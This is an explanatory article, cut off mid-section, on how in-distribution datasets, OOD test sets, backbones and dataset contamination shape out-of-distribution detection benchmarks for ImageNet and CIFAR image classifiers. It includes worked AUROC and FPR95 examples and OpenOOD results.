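# Choosing in-distribution datasets for out-of-distribution and uncertainty benchmarks in computer vision

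## What does an out-of-distribution benchmark measure, and which datasets does it need?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising that an input lies outside the range of data a trained model covers. In computer vision, the model is usually an image classifier, and the inputs to detect are mostly pictures of things missing from its list of classes. An OOD benchmark treats one dataset as known and images from elsewhere as unknown, then measures how well a method separates the two. Most large-scale benchmarks use ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, as the known dataset. Researchers also pretrain networks on ImageNet and draw many of the unknown images from it, so a single test can use it in several roles.

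For any photograph, a classifier trained on ImageNet-1K, the 1,000-class set from ImageNet's recognition challenge, outputs 1,000 probabilities that add up to 1. The classes include zebra but not giraffe, and there is no output for "none of these". Given a photograph of a giraffe, the network therefore spreads all of its probability over 1,000 wrong answers, and a large share may well land on zebra. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector adds a rule that converts the network's response into a single number and rejects the image when that number is too low. The stakes are clearest in medicine. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a diagnostic system that, without such a rule, would assign an unknown disease to a known category.

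*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) sets out the task of out-of-distribution detection and its usual measures. It also sets out a related task, predicting which in-distribution images a classifier will get wrong. Calibration and selective prediction belong with this second task.

### What counts as a different distribution

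The in-distribution (ID) dataset contains the classes the classifier should recognise, here those of ImageNet-1K. Deciding what counts as out-of-distribution (OOD) is harder, because any two collections of photographs differ in some respect. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of shift in the joint distribution P(X, Y), where X is the image and Y its class. Covariate shift changes only P(X). For example, a pencil drawing of a zebra looks unlike the training photographs, but its label is still zebra. Semantic shift introduces new classes, such as giraffe, which is not in ImageNet-1K. This changes P(Y), and also P(X) because the new classes bring new images. For most classification tasks, the paper takes "distribution" to mean the distribution of labels, so an OOD test set should share no class with the ID dataset.

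Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, define semantic shift more narrowly, as a change in P(Y|X) while P(X) stays the same. Read literally, this definition excludes the giraffe, because its photograph is a new kind of input as well as a new class. The definition makes more sense as an ideal for building a benchmark, where unknown images should differ from known ones only in class. Their examples of covariate shift are ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur and other damage, and ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes. For semantic shift, they use ImageNet classes outside the 1,000. Places, a dataset of scene photographs, mixes the two kinds of shift because both the classes and the look of the pictures change, so a detector can use either to distinguish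 them from ImageNet.

On the mainstream view, a detector should not reject the drawing of the zebra, since a good classifier ought to label it correctly. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where the safe policy may be to refuse anything unlike the training images. Whether to reject such images therefore depends on the application, and a benchmark that doesn't specify which policy applies can reward a detector for rejecting images that the classifier should have handled.

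Open-set recognition is nearly the same task as OOD detection. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, formalise it with a set C of known classes and a set U of unseen ones. Training labels come from C and test labels from C ∪ U. The system has to return probabilities over the known classes and a score for whether the image belongs to C. The two tasks differ mostly by convention. Open-set benchmarks usually split the classes of a single dataset into known and unknown, whereas OOD benchmarks keep one dataset whole and take the unknowns from others. Open-set researchers also discourage the use of extra training data, which OOD researchers permit. Splitting one dataset ensures that known and unknown images come from the same source, but the classifier is then trained on a non-standard fraction of a familiar dataset. The distinction had blurred by 2024, when Miyai, Yang and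 colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, treated open-set recognition as a hard form of OOD detection.

### Backbone, pretraining and last layer

An image classifier has two parts. The backbone turns an image x into a feature vector f(x), typically a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers. The last layer turns that vector into one raw score per class, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

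$$\ell_c(x) = w_c^{\top} f(x) + b_c, \qquad p_c(x) = \frac{\exp \ell_c(x)}{\sum_{j} \exp \ell_j(x)}$$

Here w_c and b_c are the weights and the bias that training finds for class c.

Researchers often pretrain the backbone on one dataset, usually a large one, and then adapt it to the ID dataset. Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the network, while linear probing freezes the backbone and trains only the last layer. In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) took a ResNet-101, a standard convolutional network, pretrained on ImageNet-1K. They replaced its final layer with two new ones and trained it to label the objects in PASCAL VOC and MS-COCO, two collections of everyday scenes. Experimenters can also vary the pretraining alone. *SphOR* (2025), a paper on open-set recognition, uses the same ResNet-50 design once with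 ImageNet-pretrained weights and once with random starting weights.

Pretraining makes the phrase "training distribution" ambiguous. If the pretraining data contained thousands of labelled giraffes but the ID dataset contains none, a giraffe is still OOD under the usual convention, in which the ID dataset sets the boundary. Miyai and colleagues describe an explicit version of this convention for CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts. An image is OOD when it matches none of the class names that the user supplies, whatever the pretraining data contained. This is probably the only practical definition for models with such broad training, but it changes what the benchmark measures. A high score shows that a system can tell the user's classes from other things, some of them very familiar, but not that it reacts to unfamiliar things.

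### Four detectors

Nearly all detectors compute a score S(x) for an image, accept the image as ID if S(x) ≥ λ, and reject it otherwise. They differ in the score they use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual way to set the threshold λ, which is to choose it on ID data alone so that the detector accepts a high fraction of ID images, for example 95%.

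**Maximum softmax probability (MSP)**, the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel, is the probability of the predicted class:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c \, p_c(x)$$

**Maximum logit** skips the softmax:

$$S_{\text{logit}}(x) = \max_c \, \ell_c(x)$$

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed the maximum logit because datasets with many classes contain close look-alikes. A photograph of a dog may fit two similar breeds equally well, and the softmax then divides the probability between them, even though the image is clearly ID. With three classes, for example, logits of 10, 10 and 0 give an MSP of 0.50, while logits of 4, 1 and 0 give an MSP of 0.94. The second image therefore looks more familiar by MSP, although the first looks more familiar by maximum logit, at 10 against 4. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it discards their overall level, which the maximum logit keeps.

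**Mahalanobis distance** works on the feature vector. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector μ_c of each ID class from the training images, and one covariance matrix Σ that all the classes share. The score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class mean, in units of the data's own spread:

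$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_c \; -\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where ID images vary little. If two uncorrelated feature axes have variances of 4 and 0.25, a deviation of 2 adds 1 to the squared distance on the first axis and 16 on the second. This formula is the core of the full method, which also perturbs the input slightly and combines several layers of the network.

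**k-nearest neighbours (k-NN)**, in the version of Sun and colleagues, drops the assumption that each class forms a Gaussian cloud. It scales every feature vector to length 1, so that z = f(x)/‖f(x)‖, and measures the distance to the k-th closest ID training image:

$$S_{k\text{NN}}(x) = -\,\lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert_2$$

A typical k is 50 for a small dataset such as CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and 50,000 training images.

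MSP and maximum logit are logit-based detectors, which use only the classifier's outputs. Mahalanobis distance and k-NN are feature-based detectors, which need the ID training images, or statistics computed from them, when they run. Linear probing leaves the pretrained backbone unchanged, so a feature-based score depends on the pretrained features and where the ID images fall among them, not on the new last layer. A logit-based score uses the same features, but only through the directions w_c that separate the ID classes.

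### AUROC and FPR95 by hand

Suppose a detector gives ten ID images the scores in the table below and ten OOD images the scores 0.86, 0.76, 0.66, 0.58, 0.52, 0.47, 0.41, 0.36, 0.30 and 0.22.

| ID score | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD images with a lower score | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 4 |

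AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image. Calculating it doesn't require choosing a threshold. There are 10 × 10 = 100 pairs, and the second row of the table adds up to 87, so the AUROC is 87%. Random scores would give 50% on average, and perfect separation would give 100%.

FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector wrongly accepts when the threshold λ is set to accept 95% of ID images. A lower FPR95 is better. With ten ID images, accepting nine would give only 90%, so λ has to drop to the lowest ID score, 0.45. Six of the ten OOD images score at least 0.45, so the FPR95 is 60%.

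FPR95 depends heavily on the worst-scoring ID images, while AUROC depends on the whole ranking. If the weakest ID image scored 0.60 instead of 0.45, the FPR95 would fall from 60% to 30%, and the AUROC would rise from 87% to 90%. The same difference exists in real test sets, although they are much larger and no single image has such influence.

The calculation above treats ID as the positive class, but *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats OOD as positive. AUROC is the same either way, but FPR95 is not. With OOD as positive, FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of OOD images. On these twenty scores, that is 50% instead of 60%. FPR95 values from papers with opposite conventions are therefore not comparable.

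### The datasets and their overlaps

Both measures depend on the pair of datasets used, one in-distribution and one OOD. The same detector on the same backbone scores differently on different OOD images, so benchmarks test against several OOD sets. A modern test uses up to four kinds of data.

| Dataset | Function | Example with ImageNet-1K as ID |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining dataset | Shapes the backbone | ImageNet-21K, the full collection of about 21,000 classes |
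| ID dataset | Trains the final classifier, sets the threshold, supplies the known test images | ImageNet-1K |
| OOD test sets | Supply the unknown test images | iNaturalist (plants and animals), Textures, ImageNet-O |
| Auxiliary outliers (optional) | Give examples of "none of these" during training | ImageNet-21K without the 1,000 ID classes |

The OOD entries come from the ImageNet-1K benchmark that *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) assembled from seven outside datasets. The paper groups OOD sets into near-OOD, where ideally only the classes change, and far-OOD, where the image style clearly changes too.

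Any two of these datasets can overlap by sharing images, only classes, or only a source and a visual style. Four of the possible overlaps affect how to interpret a score.

Pretraining data can overlap with the ID dataset. Vaze and colleagues tested networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. ImageNet-1K is a subset of ImageNet-21K, so the backbone had already trained on the ID classes before fine-tuning. This is the mildest kind of overlap, since a classifier is supposed to learn its ID classes. It would be more serious if the pretraining data included the ID test images, because those images might then score higher than new images of the same classes.

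Pretraining can expose a network to a benchmark's OOD classes. Vaze and colleagues chose their unknown classes from ImageNet-21K categories outside ImageNet-1K, but they note that one of their networks, a vision transformer, had been pretrained on categories from these "unseen" sets. The same problem can arise with ImageNet-O, whose images also come from ImageNet-21K classes outside ImageNet-1K. Hendrycks and colleagues, whose PASCAL VOC and MS-COCO classifiers had ImageNet-1K backbones, avoided this overlap by picking 20 OOD classes that appear in neither ImageNet-1K nor the ID datasets.

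Images in the OOD dataset can contain ID classes. For example, a photograph labelled "giraffe", an OOD class, may have a zebra, an ID class, in the background. A detector that accepts it is arguably right, but the benchmark counts an error. If the OOD image above with a score of 0.86 were such a photograph, removing it would leave 82 correctly ordered pairs out of 90 and raise the AUROC from 87% to 91% with no change to the detector. The two datasets can also share whole classes. TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, often serves as OOD data for CIFAR-10, and Yang and colleagues had to remove 1,207 of its images for the OpenOOD benchmark because they showed CIFAR-10 classes.

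*Auxiliary outliers with OOD.* Outlier Exposure, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, trains the classifier on ID images in the ordinary way and adds a penalty whenever its probabilities on outlier images depart from uniform:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{ID}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \lambda_{\text{OE}}\; \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{outliers}}\left[H(\mathcal{U};\, p(x'))\right]$$

H is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution 𝒰 and the network's output, and λ_OE sets the weight of the penalty. The test is fair only if the outliers and the OOD test images are disjoint. For this reason, the method's inventors removed every ImageNet-1K image from the full ImageNet collection when they used it as outliers for classifiers of TinyImageNet and of scenes. An ImageNet-1K classifier that trained with the remaining ImageNet-21K classes as outliers and was then tested on ImageNet-O would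 break this rule, because the test classes would be among the outliers. Deleting shared images is not enough, because the two sets can still contain very similar ones. Wang and colleagues therefore measure this overlap by distance in feature space.

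## Why is ImageNet the usual in-distribution dataset, and does the choice change which method wins?

Early work on OOD detection used much smaller ID datasets than ImageNet. MNIST has ten classes of handwritten digits at 28 × 28 pixels, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have 10 and 100 classes of photographs at 32 × 32. In *MOS*, Huang and Li (2021) objected that deployed systems such as autonomous vehicles handle far larger images and many more categories, and they doubted that methods developed on small datasets would transfer. Yang and colleagues also noted in the first OpenOOD paper that some scores on the small benchmarks already exceeded 99%, where a gain from 99.2% to 99.4% means little.

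### Many classes and four new test sets

Huang and Li supported their objection by varying the number of ID classes. They drew random subsets of 50 to 1,000 classes from ImageNet-1K, took 700 training images per class, and measured how well MSP rejected the same OOD images each time. The average FPR95 rose from 17.34% with 50 classes to 76.94% with 1,000.

Two things probably make detection harder as the number of classes grows. An unknown image has more chances to resemble a known class, and known images score lower because more of the classes look alike. ImageNet-1K includes more than a hundred dog breeds, while a random 50-class subset would contain about six. The experiment therefore changes both the number of classes and how fine-grained they are, and it doesn't show which matters more. The paper's general set-up also uses a backbone trained on all of ImageNet-1K and fits only the last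 layer. If this experiment did the same, even the 50-class classifier used features learned from 1,000 classes.

Their own method, Minimum Others Score (MOS), divides the 1,000 classes into eight groups, such as animals, plants and artifacts. Each group has its own softmax and an extra output, "others", for images that belong elsewhere. The score is

$$S_{\text{MOS}}(x) = -\min_{1 \le k \le 8} \; p^{k}_{\text{others}}(x)$$

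A zebra should get a low "others" probability in the animal group, which gives it a high score, while an image that fits none of the eight groups should get a high "others" probability in all of them. On the iNaturalist images, the FPR95 of MSP rose from 21.02% to 63.36% as the number of classes increased from 50 to 1,000, while that of MOS rose by only 4.76 points.

The test images have had more influence than the method. Huang and Li assembled four OOD sets for ImageNet-1K and published the data and the list of categories, so other researchers could reuse them directly:

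| OOD set | Contents |
|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 10,000 photographs of 110 plant classes |
| SUN | 10,000 images of 50 nature-related scene categories |
| Places | 10,000 images of 50 scene categories |
| Textures | All 5,640 images of a texture dataset |

The categories in the four out-of-distribution test sets were chosen by hand to avoid those of ImageNet-1K, but some images may still contain ImageNet objects. Averaged over the four sets, MOS reached an AUROC of 90.11%, against 79.29% for MSP. On Textures, however, KL matching, an earlier method that compares an image's class probabilities with typical ones, beat MOS by 87.07% to 81.23%. Mahalanobis distance did worse than chance on iNaturalist, with an AUROC of 46.33%, but had a better FPR95 than MOS on Textures.

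The four sets remain in use. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), which proposes a detector for vision-language models, tests ImageNet-1K against what it calls the "traditional Four-OOD datasets". The detector averages 97.43% AUROC on them and 82.03% on a near-OOD benchmark. Scores on the four sets are thus approaching the ceiling that made the small benchmarks uninformative.

### The OpenOOD benchmarks

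Even with a shared set of test images, researchers still picked their own dataset pairs, and some reported results only where their method did well. Yang and colleagues built OpenOOD to run many methods with the same code on the same data. The first version, from 2022, had four OOD benchmarks, with MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K as the ID datasets. Its developers acknowledged as a weakness that they ran every method only once, so they could not measure random variation.

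*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) dropped MNIST as an ID dataset, added a 200-class version of ImageNet, and changed many of the OOD sets.

| ID dataset | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
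| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 ImageNet-21K categories, NINCO has 5,879 hand-selected images, and OpenImage-O comes from Open Images, another large photograph collection.

For the CIFAR datasets, near-OOD and far-OOD sets are distinguished by what their images show. CIFAR-100 is near CIFAR-10 because both show objects, whereas sets of digits or textures are far. Zhang and colleagues found this rule hard to apply to ImageNet-1K, whose 1,000 classes are so varied that almost anything is close to some of them. They therefore ran the detectors first and labelled a set near-OOD if the detectors did poorly on it. The first version of OpenOOD had grouped iNaturalist and OpenImage-O with the sets closest to ImageNet, but v1.5 moved both to far-OOD. A "near" label on ImageNet therefore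 means that a set was hard for the detectors of 2023, without explaining why, and a new kind of detector could do worse on a "far" set than on a "near" one.

ImageNet-200 exists mainly to save computation. It has the same OOD sets as ImageNet-1K but a fifth of the classes. Its classes are those of ImageNet-R, so models can also be tested on images in different styles. The other 800 ImageNet classes are available as auxiliary outliers during training, whereas OpenOOD v1.5 provides none for ImageNet-1K. Trained with these outliers, Outlier Exposure reached a near-OOD AUROC of 84.84% on ImageNet-200, against 83.34% for MSP on an ordinary classifier. On far-OOD images it was slightly worse, at 89.02% against 90.13%.

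### Do rankings carry over?

Doubts about a universal best method predate OpenOOD v1.5. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared MSP, Mahalanobis distance and ODIN, which refines MSP by rescaling the logits and slightly altering the input. They tested these well-known detectors on 16 pairs of small ID and OOD datasets, using ResNet-34 throughout and no OOD images for tuning. No detector beat another on all 16 pairs. Mahalanobis distance came closest, beating MSP on 14 pairs and ODIN on 12.

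This tendency is fairly strong, but it depended on the amount of training data. When Tajwar and colleagues kept only 10% of each ID training set, Mahalanobis distance beat MSP on 7 pairs and beat ODIN on 3. They attribute the drop in Mahalanobis distance's performance to the covariance matrix, which takes many images to estimate.

They also built two artificial two-dimensional datasets to show that such reversals can come from the position of the OOD data rather than from faulty code. In one, the OOD points lie far from every ID point and far from the boundary between the classes. A linear classifier grows more confident with distance from its boundary, so MSP gives every OOD point a higher confidence score than any ID point. Its AUROC is 0%, while a distance-based detector scores 100%. In the other, the OOD points lie close to the boundary and near a few stray ID points, and MSP scores 100%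 while the distance-based detector scores 32.5%.

Zhang and colleagues extend the comparison to ImageNet. The table below gives near-OOD AUROC for five post-hoc detectors, which work on an already trained classifier. ReAct clips unusually large values in the feature vector, and ASH removes many of the values and rescales the rest. The ranks in brackets are among fifteen post-hoc methods that ran on all four ID datasets, not counting MSP, temperature scaling, ODIN and OpenMax.

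| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN | 90.64 (1) | 80.18 (4) | 81.57 (7) | 71.10 (11) |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.20 (7) | 58.69 (13) | 61.93 (13) | 55.44 (13) |
| Maximum logit | 87.52 (5) | 81.05 (1) | 82.90 (1) | 76.46 (5) |
| ReAct | 87.11 (6) | 80.77 (3) | 81.87 (5) | 77.38 (2) |
| ASH | 75.27 (12) | 78.20 (8) | 82.38 (4) | 78.17 (1) |

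k-NN, the best method on CIFAR-10, falls to eleventh on ImageNet-1K, while ASH rises from twelfth to first. Some of the smaller changes in rank are probably noise. On CIFAR-100, the top five methods are within one percentage point of each other, so their exact order means little. The changes for k-NN and ASH are much too large to be noise.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When the fifteen methods are ranked by their published near-OOD scores, the ImageNet-1K ranking has a correlation of 0.21 with the CIFAR-10 ranking, 0.69 with CIFAR-100 and 0.84 with ImageNet-200. A few methods do badly almost everywhere, which pushes all three figures up. Even so, the CIFAR-10 ranking is a poor guide to the ImageNet-1K ranking, while the ImageNet-200 ranking is a reasonable one.

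Methods that change how the classifier trains also rank differently across datasets. RotPred, which also trains the network to recognise how far an image has been rotated, reached 92.68% near-OOD and 96.62% far-OOD on CIFAR-10, ahead of every post-hoc method. On ImageNet-1K it scored 76.52% and 90.00%, behind ReAct and ASH.

### What changes a ranking?

Changing the ID dataset from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet-1K also means larger images, more and finer classes, different OOD sets, and usually a different network. The first OpenOOD, for instance, used ResNet-18 classifiers for CIFAR and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

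In the v1.5 scores, the number of classes, or the finer distinctions that come with it, seems to affect the ranking of methods more than resolution does. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 differ greatly in resolution and share no near-OOD set, but their numbers of classes differ only twofold, and their rankings of the fifteen methods correlate at 0.91. The correlation is only 0.64 between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have the same resolution and similar OOD sets but differ tenfold in classes. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from a few datasets that weren't chosen to separate the two effects.

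Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, examined whether a network's features explain how detectors rank. They measured how tightly the features of each class cluster around their mean and how well the class means align with the last layer's weights. They tested CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with coarser classes, and TinyImageNet. The correlation between these measurements and the detectors' rankings ranged from 0.37 to 0.70, depending on how the network was trained. Detectors that rely on class means or class boundaries did better when the classes were tightly clustered.

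They also tested whether the measurements could predict which detectors would work well, which is a stronger test than a correlation. Their model used only the measurements, without OOD images, to shortlist detectors for networks of a different architecture. The best detector on the shortlist came closer to the best available choice than any fixed detector did, cutting the shortfall by 55 to 80%. If this holds at ImageNet scale, the ID dataset matters largely because of the features it produces, which researchers could measure directly.

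The ranking of methods on ImageNet-1K seems to depend on which OOD sets are paired with it. Both versions of OpenOOD used ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50, but their rankings differ. In 2022, k-NN had the best near-OOD AUROC of all the methods, 80.8%, compared with 69.3% for MSP. In v1.5, MSP scored 76.02% and k-NN 71.10%. The main difference between the versions is that SSB-hard and NINCO replaced the earlier near-OOD sets, although the developers also revised their code and tuning.

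The choice of OOD set can matter as much within a single benchmark. *RankOOD* (2025), which proposes a detector based on the order of the class scores, lists results for the v1.5 version of CIFAR-100. In those results, the full multi-layer form of Mahalanobis distance has an FPR95 of 2.83% when the unknown images are MNIST digits and 96.61% when they are Places365 scenes. Its average over the far-OOD sets is 66.74%, which is not close to either figure.

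The choice of OOD sets also explains why findings about ImageNet's difficulty appear to conflict. Huang and Li found that detection gets harder as classes increase, but Yang and colleagues reported in 2022 that scores were generally higher on ImageNet than on CIFAR. Huang and Li kept the OOD images fixed as they added classes, whereas OpenOOD uses different OOD sets for CIFAR and ImageNet. In OpenOOD v1.5, ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K share OOD sets, and the dataset with more classes is again harder, with MSP's near-OOD score falling from 83.34% on ImageNet-200 to 76.02% on ImageNet-1K.

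**Architecture.** Zhang and colleagues ran several post-hoc detectors on ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50 and two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. The transformers classified ID images more accurately (about 81% against 76%) but were not noticeably better at OOD detection. ASH and ReAct, the two best detectors on the ResNet-50, did much worse on the transformers. RMDS, a variant of Mahalanobis distance, suited the transformers better. Zhang and colleagues suspect that most detectors suit convolutional networks because researchers developed them on such networks.

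The training recipe can change the ranking of methods even when the ID dataset and architecture stay fixed. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet-1K with different augmentation, regularisation or pretraining. No detector was the best choice for every model. Averaged over detectors, AUROC rose with classification accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, then declined slightly as newer recipes pushed accuracy higher. The decline was pronounced for ReAct and absent for KL matching. The paper attributes it to strong regularisation, such as blending pairs of training images, which compresses the feature space and narrows the range of the largest logits, so ID and OOD scores overlap more.

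*GradPCA* (2025), which proposes another post-hoc detector, cites earlier evidence that results can vary surprisingly between training runs that differ only in their random seed. It also tests two networks for each ID dataset, one pretrained on a large general dataset and one trained on the ID data alone, because feature quality can favour some detectors over others.

MOS illustrates how these causes combine. In Huang and Li's tests, it led MSP by almost 11 points of AUROC. In v1.5, it trails MSP on ImageNet-1K, with 72.85% against 76.02% on near-OOD images and 82.75% against 85.23% on far-OOD images. The two tests used different networks and OOD sets. The MOS classifier in v1.5 was also less accurate on ID images than the standard one (72.81% against 76.18%), whereas Huang and Li found almost no loss of accuracy. We can't tell from the published figures how much each difference contributed.

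### CLIP and DINOv2 as backbones

Zhang and colleagues also compared an ordinary ImageNet-1K classifier with two models pretrained on much larger datasets, CLIP and DINOv2. CLIP classified images by matching them to class names, without further training. DINOv2 was pretrained without labels, so they added a last layer trained on ImageNet-1K. All three models used a transformer of the same size. The comparison covered only MSP and maximum logit because few other detectors worked with CLIP when it was used this way.

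CLIP was substantially better than the ordinary classifier on far-OOD images, but the near-OOD comparison was inconclusive. DINOv2 was clearly better in every OOD test and also classified ID images more accurately. Zhang and colleagues concluded that large pretrained models are promising for OOD detection. Their comparison doesn't isolate the reason, because the models differ in training method and in the amount and content of their data.

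### Why researchers stay with ImageNet

ImageNet remains the usual ID dataset in large part because of its public checkpoints. Anyone can download an accurate ImageNet-1K classifier, which is all a post-hoc detector needs. Zhang and colleagues kept the original training set of 1.2 million images unchanged so that any existing checkpoint would work with their benchmark. The example code on OpenOOD's website, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), loads a public ResNet-50 and evaluates it in a few lines.

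Because of this convenience, many results come from the same few networks. The ResNet-50 in that example is the older of two standard versions in torchvision, a widely used software library. The newer version uses one of the training recipes that Krumpl and colleagues associate with compressed features. A detector that performs best on the older version may therefore do worse on the newer one, which a practitioner would download today for its higher accuracy.

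Limited computing power also affects which methods are compared on ImageNet. Yang and colleagues did their main development and testing on two consumer graphics cards, so they left out every method that would have required training on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues report that post-hoc methods lead on ImageNet-1K, but even in v1.5 several training methods have no result there. They suggest that the training methods they did test may need larger models or longer training to perform at their best.

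Comparability with published results is probably the hardest advantage to replace. Zhang and colleagues surveyed more than 100 papers from major conferences and found no consistent choice of ID and OOD datasets. OpenOOD's leaderboards gave researchers a shared set of results to compare against, and new papers still use them. The supplement to the conference version of *RankOOD* (2026), for example, reports 35 baselines for each ID dataset. Anyone who proposes a new ID dataset has to train the classifiers, assemble OOD images that share no classes with it, and rerun a similar number of methods before they can make the same comparisons.

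## How many "out-of-distribution" test images show in-distribution objects?

An OOD test set for ImageNet-1K must exclude objects from that dataset's 1,000 classes. Researchers have mostly tried to do this by comparing class names and dropping the ones that matched. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) instead inspected 400 random images from each common OOD set. It counted an image as ID if any object in it, including in the background, belonged to an ID class, regardless of the image's label.

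| OOD set | Source of the images | Share showing an ID object |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Scene photographs | 59.5% |
| Species | iNaturalist photographs of species outside ImageNet-21K | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | ImageNet-21K | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21K | 41.6% |
| COOD | ImageNet-21K | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | ImageNet-21K | 32.1% |
| 360OpenSet | Classes in the 2010 ImageNet challenge but not the 2012 one | 26.9% |
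| Textures | Photographs of patterns | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Open Images | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | iNaturalist | 2.5% |

Each figure is the share of ID images among all images labelled ID or OOD. Bitterwolf and colleagues left out unclear images, which made up at most 6.7% of any sample. With about 400 images per set, a share near one half has a margin of error of roughly five percentage points. The order of the top three sets is therefore uncertain, but the gap between them and the bottom two is far too large to be due to chance.

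The two cleanest sets were selected more carefully. Human labellers judged the OpenImage-O images to be OOD, and Huang and Li picked the plant classes by hand. Photographs of wild plants also probably contain few other objects.

### Shared classes and stray objects

Bitterwolf and colleagues distinguish two kinds of contamination. In categorical contamination, a class in the OOD set is the same as an ID class or falls within one. For example, Places contains hayfields, cornfields and lagoons, and ImageNet-1K has classes for hay, corn, seashore and lakeshore. The largest of the ten groups in Species is fungi, and ImageNet-1K has a mushroom class.

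Incidental contamination occurs when the OOD class is a legitimate choice but the image also shows something from an ID class. A photograph of the sky may include an airplane, and a photograph of a table knife often includes a plate. In Textures, images in the "striped" class often show zebras.

Removing the overlapping classes deals only with categorical contamination. Earlier researchers had made a version of Textures without four of its 47 patterns (bubbly, honeycombed, cobwebbed and spiralled) because they matched ImageNet-1K classes, but Bitterwolf and colleagues still found ID objects in 20.0% of the images from the other 43.

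ImageNet-21K is a particularly risky source of OOD classes when ImageNet-1K is the ID dataset. Both take their classes from WordNet, which arranges nouns in a hierarchy from broad to narrow. No ImageNet-1K class contains another, but an ImageNet-21K class can contain an ImageNet-1K class or fall within one. Removing only the 1,000 exact matches therefore leaves "rainbow lorikeet" and "king vulture" in the OOD set, even though "lorikeet" and "vulture" are ID classes.

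Checking the hierarchy doesn't solve the problem either, because WordNet doesn't record every overlap. "Police dog" is neither above nor below any other dog class, yet most of its pictures show German shepherds, which are an ID class. OOD images can also contain ID objects in the background or beside the labelled object, because an ImageNet label covers only one of the objects in a picture. Automatic filtering would need a detector good enough to solve the task the test set is meant to pose. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore conclude that a clean and difficult OOD set requires someone to check the images by eye.

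Selecting images for difficulty also risks contamination, as in ImageNet-O, a set of 2,000 images from 2021. Its creators started with ImageNet-21K images outside the ImageNet-1K classes and kept those that a ResNet-50, trained on 200 of the ImageNet-1K classes, assigned to one of those 200 with high confidence. This rule finds images that fool the network, but it also favours images that contain a real ID object, because such an object can also produce high confidence. Some of the classes themselves overlap, such as "analytical balance" with the ID class "scale" and "pickle" with "cucumber".

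Early users assumed that ImageNet-O contained no in-distribution objects. *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O* (Srivastava, Jain and Thigle, 2022) described the dataset's classes as different from those of ImageNet-1K. The paper's best AUROC was 82.18%, from ODIN on a ResNet-152 with settings tuned on ImageNet-O itself. Scores have since risen considerably. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.8% for the best of 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a large vision transformer.

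### How contamination changes the scores

The effect on FPR95 follows from a short formula. Let p be the share of contaminated images in the OOD set, c the detector's false positive rate on the clean OOD images, and a the share of contaminated images that it accepts:

$$\text{measured FPR} = (1-p)\,c + p\,a$$

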